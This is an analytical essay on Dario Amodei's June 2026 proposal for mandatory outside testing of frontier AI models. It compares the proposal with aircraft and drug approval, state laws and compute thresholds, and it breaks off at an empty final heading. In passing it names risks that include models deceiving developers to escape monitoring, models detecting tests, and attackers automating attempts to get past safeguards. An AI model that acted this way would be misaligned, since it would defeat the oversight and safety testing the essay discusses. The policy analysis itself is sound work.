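# Dario Amodei's June 2026 Proposal for Mandatory Safety Testing of Frontier AI Models

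## What Amodei proposed and why he changed his position

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful AI models and for the government to have the power to keep unsafe ones off the market. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so the rules would apply to his own company. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company released two policy documents with the essay: the Advanced AI Framework, which outlines safety legislation, and the Economic Policy Framework, which covers job losses.

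The essay covers five areas of policy, including taxation and export controls, and begins with safety regulation. Amodei proposes that the United States regulate frontier AI as it does cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer trains one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (measured in FLOP), is a rough proxy for capability, with the advantage that developers can calculate it in advance.

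California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. Neither does use by the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its outputs, monitoring users and limiting who gets access. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack a model or a company's defences to find failures before an adversary does. Developers report these tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities and limits.

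### The five elements

Amodei's regulatory proposal has five elements. First, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably detect, correct or stop), and automated research that could speed up the other three. Second, the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model if the assessment found unacceptable risks. Amodei limits this power to the four risks and wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Third, the testing could be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Fourth, developers would have to protect their model weights to a high standard, regularly attack their own defences to test them, and work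 with the government against major threat actors. Fifth, they would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

Anthropic (2026) adds detail to this outline in its Advanced AI Framework (the "June framework"). The security duty extends beyond the model weights to training infrastructure, partners' access and the company's own insiders, because a model that is safe to deploy may no longer be safe once stolen. The framework replaces "promptly" with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Reportable incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The framework also keeps disclosure duties, including system cards and a report on overall risk at least every six months.

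The company is more tentative about blocking releases than Amodei, its chief executive. He writes that the release of a model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". In its June framework, the company agrees that there should "ultimately" be some way to block or deter such releases, but it lists several possible approaches and says policymakers could begin with less strict measures.

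### From mandatory tests to disclosure and back

Amodei had made a similar proposal three years earlier. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), for a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, he compared the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes and said that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests, both during development and before release. Several companies had just promised the White House that they would run tests of this kind. He suggested that legislation could go further by requiring tests for all models and allowing only those that passed to be deployed. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also warned that the science of testing AI was at a very early stage, far behind that for aircraft and cars.

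California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety and security protocols that met a set standard. Testing, for example, had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in a letter signed by Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, that it did not support the bill as it stood. Anthropic wanted to remove the Division from the bill and let companies decide what went into their protocols, which they would have to publish. A company whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it.

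The legislature adopted many of these amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August, Amodei himself wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. It was still concerned about the state's role in audits and about court orders against developers before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

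Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 8 September 2025, praising its use of disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 became law three weeks later. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when deploying a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, and they must not make materially false statements about any of this. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

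New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too vague and obtained amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rule-making authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gives the reporting deadline and penalties.

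Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Amodei lists SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass by early 2026, although Governor JB Pritzker didn't sign it until 6 July, almost a month after the essay.

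| | Signed | Outside check | Incident report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | None required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, final version March 2026 | None; audit duty dropped | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
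| June framework | Proposal only | Evaluator reviews the developer's risk claims | 15 days | Fines that scale with global revenue; possible bans on deployment |

The June framework is stricter than state law on some points but more lenient on incident reporting. It proposes a 15-day deadline, although two states have already set theirs at 72 hours. Anthropic had also asked California in July 2024 to extend the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, arguing that a shorter one would distract the people dealing with the incident.

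### Was it a matter of timing?

Amodei gives two reasons for having waited, one of them political. He writes that measures such as disclosure laws were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible while most policymakers still saw AI as another consumer technology. The legislative record supports this account. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

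The other reason is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. In a footnote about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, Amodei writes that if a company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements of little value will very likely take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

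The 95% figure seems to be an illustration, since Amodei gives no data to support it. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic reported that its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and that the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities, which is consistent with the footnote. But after two launches the company also called the policy effective and the burden reasonable, which is hard to reconcile with almost all of the effort being wasted.

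Much of the 2024 correspondence concerns timing. In July, Anthropic granted that enforcement before any harm might make sense in a more mature industry. In August, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules could suit AI "in as little as 2-3 years", and he named aerospace and automobiles as industries where they work. The essay appeared a little under 22 months later, so on this reading he kept roughly to his own schedule.

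In the letters, the company also objected to the power itself, and the essay does not address that objection. In July 2024 the company warned that the Frontier Model Division would have very wide latitude and might do damage "depending on its opinions or political agenda". In August Amodei still regarded the Attorney General's authority to seek injunctions before any harm as a "vector for overreach". An injunction against releasing a model closely resembles the blocking power he now requests, and a regulator can have a political agenda just as easily once the industry has matured.

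Anthropic never ruled out enforcement before harm. Its July 2024 letter would have kept it for three purposes, one of them "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". The June framework widens that exception but tries to address the company's earlier concern by offering options under which an agency could act only on listed violations, or only through a court. Anthropic reversed its position more clearly on the agency itself. In 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed agency, and it now wants one that reviews who falls under the law, may license evaluators and can seek to stop deployments. Timing explains why Amodei now accepts binding standards, but not why he trusts officials more. The proposed limits on their discretion suggest that he trusts them only somewhat more.

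Amodei's 2023 testimony fits the timing account worst, because he asked for compulsory tests with a pass mark when, by his own description, the science was least ready. He also urged senators to set policy for where the technology would be in two or three years. But in the essay he advises against getting ahead of events and reserves harsher measures for a time when AI systems are more like weaponizable nuclear material than airplanes.

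Amodei cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that made the cyber risk from frontier AI clear, as the evidence that changed his mind. He had expected disclosure to show lawmakers which risks to target, but the disclosure laws did not supply that evidence. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027.

### Six premises

Amodei does not set out his case in numbered steps, but it depends on six claims:

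1. The risks are now definite enough to regulate. Amodei regards the cyber risk as present, expects that biological risks may soon follow, and thinks that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind.
2. Disclosure cannot stop a dangerous release.
3. Tests can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones. If they cannot, a blocking decision rests on guesswork, and so does a clean bill of health.
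4. Lawmakers can keep a narrow blocking power from abuse.
5. Release is the right moment to check. A model that does its damage inside the company, or after someone steals it, would escape a check at that point.
6. Legislators can make the law in time. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that the first official steps, including an executive order from the Trump administration that he welcomes, lag at least a year behind the technology.

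The second premise depends mostly on the text of the disclosure laws. Suppose a developer's own assessment shows that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and that users can bypass the safeguards fairly easily. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of this assessment by the time it releases the model, but no official has to read it first. If the company's framework allows that level of risk, honest publication satisfies the disclosure duty and the company can release the model immediately. If the framework forbids the release and the company goes ahead anyway, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but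 even that would have been small compared with the revenue from a leading model. SB 53 doesn't empower anyone to halt the release in either case.

Illinois's SB 315 does more to verify that developers follow their rules than to stop them from releasing a model. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. SB 315 supplies one, a yearly audit. But the auditor checks whether the company did what the statute and its framework require, so a company with a lax framework can pass. The audit may also reach a model months after its release. The one outright condition on operating is that, from 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine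 for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Disclosure can still influence a release, even though it cannot block one. A company that must describe its risk assessment publicly and truthfully, and whose employees are legally protected if they speak up, has reason to fix the worst problems beforehand. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But disclosure works best on companies that care about their reputation. Anthropic wrote in the same endorsement that it and many of its competitors already followed the practices SB 53 requires, so the law mainly keeps careful companies doing what they already did. Anthropic also voluntarily submits its models to government testers in the United States and Britain before deployment, but SB 53 does not require less willing competitors to do the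 same.

Amodei had conceded the second premise by August 2024, when he wrote to Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". The remedies he listed were stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with an incentive to prevent them, and regulation through insurance. He did not list a blocking power. The statutes also show that disclosure is weak, so some stronger incentive is needed, but this doesn't establish which one.

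The choice between liability and blocking a release depends on the size of the harm. Liability deters a company that expects to be solvent when a claim arrives and expects a court to be able to trace the damage to its model. For a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars, both conditions could hold for a large developer, and the threat of paying damages might achieve much of what Amodei wants from a regulator. An engineered pandemic would exceed any company's ability to pay, and damages awarded afterward would not undo the deaths. The power to block a model before release is best justified for harms on that scale.

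## How aircraft and drugs are approved, and how far AI resembles them

Amodei likens frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but the FAA is the only regulator he names as a model. He acknowledges that the comparison may hold only for the present stage of AI's development. He mentions the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only later in the essay, as an agency whose sceptical assumptions could hold back the medicines he expects from AI.

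The choice of comparison matters because cars, aircraft and drugs are regulated differently. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and the government can order a recall afterwards. Aircraft and drugs need official approval first. The FAA assesses whether an aircraft is safe and leaves buyers to judge its usefulness. The FDA requires proof that a drug works, and it tolerates serious side effects if the benefit is large enough. Taken literally, the FAA approach would hold AI developers to a safety standard that isn't relaxed for very useful models, and would not require them to prove that a model is useful.

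### Certifying an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for the factory that will build it, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. Most of the approval work concerns the design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with an approved factory can get airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds to the approved design "without further showing".

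The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps in certifying an aircraft. The manufacturer presents the design, and the agency fixes the "certification basis", the rules that this aircraft must meet. If the design has features that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for them. The manufacturer then drafts plans for showing compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and test flights follow. The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended version of an existing one.

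The FAA sets a numerical target for the most serious failures. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is.

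The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service. A new field could start with an equally rough target, provided that its early failures were survivable enough to learn from.

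The agency has delegated part of its checking since the 1920s. Its certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all American civil aviation products. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of the manufacturer's employees performs checks on the government's behalf. The FAA says this is not self-certification because it supervises these units and remains directly involved with new features.

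If a danger emerges in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of the type. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents but can only make recommendations. Because it doesn't write rules or certify anything, it has no earlier approval of its own to defend.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft approved under this system crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as an amended version of an existing model, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. Its new software function, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how MCAS relied on only one of the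 two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Another bad sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

A rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented one faulty sensor from doing this. But the rule covers only failures classed as catastrophic, and the classification depends partly on how the manufacturer expects pilots to respond. If it expects them to recover quickly, the malfunction falls into a milder class, where one sensor may be enough. The NTSB found that the crews had not responded as Boeing, relying on FAA guidance, assumed in its hazard assessments. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the pilots had faced multiple alarms and alerts at once, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.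 The FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft listed the single sensor first among the safety issues.

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. FAA specialists had even tested MCAS in flight. But the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, and the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that the employees acting for the government were adequately independent. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in their report and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it oversaw.

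The FAA was also slow to respond. After the first crash, it issued an emergency directive about the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded them only after the second crash, for 20 months, as Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters. Congress later told the agency to have manufacturers clearly document certain failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

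As written, Amodei's plan is stricter about independence than the FAA's process, because he wants a third party to do the testing. Independence would have helped with the pressure on Boeing's staff, but an outsider who accepted the same assumption about pilots would have passed the aircraft too. AI developers make similar assumptions. A company may argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because its staff will notice an attacker and close the account in time. An evaluator would have to test whether staff can do this under realistic conditions, with many false alarms arriving at once, rather than just confirm that the monitoring system exists.

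### Approving a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author Carson Ezell describe the FDA's method as approval regulation, in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. They explain that a company first tests a new molecule on animals and needs the agency's permission before trying it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a massive file with the results and its manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. Amodei says the whole process typically takes seven to eight years.

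The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after weighing its benefits against its risks for that use, so a cancer drug can be far more toxic than a headache pill and still be approved. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects, can demand further trials or a new label, and can take the drug off the market.

Drug regulation is weaker after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Companies have much less reason to finish such studies quickly once a product is on sale.

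American regulators gradually gained the power to keep drugs off the market, mostly after people had died. The 1906 statute did not require approval before sale. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required review before marketing. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that drugs were effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which recounts this history, concludes that AI regulators should act before a comparable disaster. Amodei makes a similar argument, but drug regulators learned what to look for mainly from disasters, and AI regulators who act before one would lack that evidence.

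### Three million clean trials

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

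To show with this confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Drug trials are too small to rule out rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. The FDA therefore has to keep monitoring drugs after it approves them. Aircraft makers can't practically show a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour through flight testing alone. It would take three billion hours without the failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

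Aircraft engineers get around this problem by calculating the failure rate of the whole aircraft from the failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft crashes only when two sensors fail in the same hour, and each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in ten billion per hour, ten times better than the target. Engineers can establish each sensor's rate with about 300,000 failure-free hours on test benches and in service. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent. If one sensor failure in 1,000 comes from a cause that disables both, such as ice, that cause alone produces one double failure per 100 million hours, ten times worse than the target. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

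Software does not wear out like a sensor, and it often has too many possible states to test them all. For software, the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

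Neither method carries over to a frontier model. Developers write the training procedure, but the model's behaviour results from the training. No written requirement corresponds to a particular group of weights the way a specification corresponds to a line of aircraft software. Engineers also can't break the model into parts with known failure rates and calculate how often it will, for example, help with a weapon. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, might eventually provide some of the missing theory, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell still considered it an open question whether researchers could learn much about large models from such methods.

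Evidence about AI safety therefore depends heavily on trials. A developer can run three million automated prompts far more easily than an airline can fly three billion hours. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If the three million prompts are rewordings of 1,000 basic requests, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the developer effectively has only 1,000 trials and a bound of 0.3%. The prompts may also differ from those a determined attacker would write, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

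Even a valid test result would provide only limited reassurance. A model that fails once in a million requests and answers 100 million requests a day fails 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for making a pathogen.

Part of aviation's method applies to AI. A developer can protect a model with several layers of safeguards, so that no single failure leads to disaster. But it shouldn't multiply the layers' failure rates to get an overall rate unless it can show that the layers fail independently, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a filter built from a similar model. When a new system lacks adequate data, the FAA also lets manufacturers build in extra safety margin and reduce it as they gain experience. An AI developer could do much the same by releasing a model first to a small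 group of known users.

### The comparison point by point

| | Aircraft | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Approved design | Fixed molecule | Retraining and added tools change what it can do |
| Known failure modes | Decades of accidents and engineering analysis | Well-studied harms, such as liver damage | Clearer for cyber and biological misuse than for loss of control |
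| Defined use | Flight within stated limits | Stated illness and dose | Almost any task involving text or code |
| Adversarial users | Safety analysis leaves out sabotage | Seldom the main danger | Central to the cyber and biological risks |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly people on board | Mostly patients | Often people who never used the model |
| Copying | Needs a factory | Needs a manufacturer | Needs only a copy of the weights |

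Perhaps the most practical difficulty is that the product can change. Carpenter and Ezell note that further training, or the software in which a company embeds a model, can change its risks, which makes it hard to say what counts as a new product. For example, a model might pass a cyber test when it can only write text, but that result would not cover a version with the same weights connected to tools that run code and scan networks. A certificate would have to cover a model together with its tools and safeguards, and specify which changes require a new test.

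Aircraft and medical device regulators have not solved the problem of how to review changes to approved products either. The 737 MAX was approved as an amendment to a design first certified in 1967, and the inspector general criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old models. Manufacturers can bring a medical device to market faster by comparing it with an approved one. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how a series of these comparisons has let devices drift from the use that regulators originally approved. AI developers update their models so often that comparing each version only with the previous one would risk the same drift.

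Researchers disagree about whether FDA-style approval should extend to AI models, which lack the defined use of a drug. AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA-style checks translate most directly to finished applications, where a regulator can ask whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose, and that they may be intractable for the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval stage for the model itself, because its risks spread to everything built on it, and a second stage for some high-risk applications. It concedes, however, that risk modelling for such models was "poor or non-existent" in 2023.

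Amodei's proposal covers only four risks, which makes the task more manageable than either institute assumed. An evaluator does not have to decide whether a model is safe for every purpose. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, testers can first check whether the model has the dangerous ability. If even skilled testers with full access cannot get useful help from it, the evaluator has a fairly strong case for release without estimating a failure rate. Once a model has the ability, the 3/n problem applies in full, because safety then depends on how often the safeguards fail. As models improve, more of them will have these abilities.

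For loss of control, the objection about unknown failures still largely holds. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish risks with known probabilities from events that people can list but cannot assign a probability to, and from events that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators work mostly with the first kind. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests of American financial institutions before 2008, which were competent for the scenarios people had thought of but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

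Hostile users weaken the comparison with aircraft in particular. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion target covers accidents, while airport and airline security deal with attackers. AI safety analysis should centre on attackers, and an average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from someone searching for failures. If a safeguard fails on one in a million varied attempts, somebody who automates a million attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse the successful prompt or publish it.

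Much of the harm from AI falls on people other than its users, which strengthens Amodei's case for regulation. A patient can refuse a risky drug and stands to benefit from taking it. The victims of a cyberattack on a hospital have no such choice, and market pressure from a developer's customers does not protect them. But this also makes the FDA's method of weighing benefit against risk harder to apply to AI, because the people who gain from a powerful model may not be the people it endangers.

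Certification can offer only limited protection against AI models because they can be copied. The FAA can ground a fleet and the FDA can recall a drug, but nobody can recall leaked model weights. A drug that fails its trials does no harm while it stays off the market, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves can steal and use an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether some stages of development should also require approval.

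Frontier AI suits approval regulation quite well in two respects. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide, so a regulator could probably identify most of the developers it needs to oversee. These companies also release new products often. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug firms behave well before the FDA partly because their future profits depend on its next decisions. A developer that expects to submit another model within months has a similar reason not to mislead its regulator.

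The two authors still judged in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not yet exist. They thought the greatest obstacles were enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but expected lighter rules to generate experience that could help overcome them. They also recognised that waiting is a flawed approach because the worst risks may leave no chance to learn from experience. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to an approval regime but also lists substantial groundwork that must come first.

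The analogy with aviation is therefore more limited than Amodei's comparison suggests. Regulators can now follow aviation in agreeing on the evidence in advance, having someone other than the developer examine it, and investigating accidents separately, but they can't be as confident in the result. Passing every available test would qualify a frontier model for something closer to permission for a cautious trial than a type certificate. The analogy does not settle whether a model should need official permission before release or whether regulators should only have the power to stop it.

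### Why speed up the FDA?

In the same essay, Amodei asks for faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover. He expects AI to lead to many more candidates reaching the FDA and its European counterpart, and warns that without reform they will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants the agencies to set standards now for accepting AI methods, so that the agencies can adopt these methods as soon as they work. His examples include predicting toxicity by computer to avoid tests on several animal species, and replacing some trial participants with simulated comparison groups. He suggests wider use of surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as tumour size that stand in for outcomes like survival. He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms" for accelerated approval.

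Amodei wants the state to be stricter about safety in AI but quicker in medicine, a position that is easy to call inconsistent because he heads an AI company and AI companies hope to do well in medicine. He justifies the difference by distinguishing "AI itself" from its "downstream applications". He argues that AI itself quickly creates new dangers in areas where nobody has experience. Medicine already has a demanding regulator, built on the assumption that most drug candidates fail, and he thinks AI will make that assumption outdated. He therefore worries more about delay than about missed risks in applications.

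The distinction is sound as a claim about where regulation is missing. American law requires a company to prove a new drug safe and effective before selling it, but sets no comparable test for a frontier model. A bad drug can do terrible harm, but only to people who take it before the FDA withdraws it, whereas a model that helps start an epidemic could harm millions of people who never used it. One can therefore consistently want more scrutiny of frontier models, which receive almost none, and less of the long delay in approving drugs.

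The case for relaxing drug trials is weaker because it relies on a forecast. AI may well produce drugs with larger benefits and fewer side effects, but the FDA can't know whether a particular drug is one of them until somebody tests it. Amodei argues that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. This is true for showing that a drug works, but not for detecting rare side effects, where the 3/n bound applies however the drug was discovered. If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 3,000 patients, its rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and cutting the trial to 300 patients raises that limit to 1%. Earlier approval would thus rely more on studies done after a drug goes on sale, and companies have a poor record of finishing the studies they promised.

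AI also becomes harder to separate from its applications once regulators accept its predictions as evidence. If a model's toxicity forecast replaces an animal study, patients' safety depends on the model's accuracy, which a test for Amodei's four risks would not examine. He partly anticipates the problem by asking agencies to accept such methods only once they work. If applied strictly, that condition removes most of the inconsistency, because the FDA would require evidence that the AI is reliable before trusting it, much as Amodei wants an evaluator to do with frontier models. But he also asks the agency to avoid "excessive skepticism" towards surprisingly good results, which is less consistent, because he would be unlikely to accept the same request from a developer whose new model had done surprisingly well on its safety tests.

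## Which companies would be covered, and whether that favours Anthropic

In the essay, Amodei asks for tests of models "above a threshold of compute" and gives no figure. The June framework has one, and it adds a test of the company's size. Anthropic would place duties on a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops AI models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

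The essay's wording would therefore require a test for a very large model developed by a small company, while the framework would place no duties on that company.

### Two models and a startup

Engineers estimate training compute with the rule of thumb FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

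Take two models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 100 billion parameters: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the line.
- With 120 billion parameters: 6 × 1.2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over it.

The developer of the larger model could get back under the threshold by cutting its training data by about 7%, which would hardly change what the model can do. Only developers near the threshold could avoid coverage this way, and the largest models are probably well above it.

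Many big models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP with at least 111 billion parameters, or about 4% of the total, active for each token. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count can't tell whether such a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

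Suppose a startup trains the 120-billion-parameter model, earns $300 million a year and spends $800 million on research. It is over the compute threshold but under both the revenue and research-spending thresholds, so it would not be covered. Such a company might not be unusual. One provision of California's vetoed SB 1047 paired 10²⁵ FLOP with a compute cost of $10 million. At that price, the startup could pay for ten such training runs with an eighth of its research budget. For a well-funded company, the revenue and spending thresholds are much harder to reach than the compute threshold, so they mostly determine who is covered.

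### Who is over the line now

CSIS compares the thresholds in American and European law:

| | Training compute | Company size | Reaching smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Yearly review of the criteria |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue | No power to designate a developer |
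| EU AI Act, strictest duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The European AI Office can designate a model |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's. But the EU has no financial threshold, so the startup in the example would face the EU's strictest duties. The spending threshold in the June framework also covers laboratories that are funded by investors and have little to sell yet, which California exempts from its main duties.

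As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes from these figures that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That would leave out Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models in the world. But the public estimates are probably incomplete, since leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

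Combining those counts with what is known about company size gives a rough estimate that the June framework would cover perhaps seven to ten developers worldwide, few enough for a new agency to know each one well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both conditions. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the spending threshold and would be covered if their own models are large enough. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance probably qualify, while smaller developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek might fall below both financial thresholds.

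### Cheaper training, copies and fine-tuning

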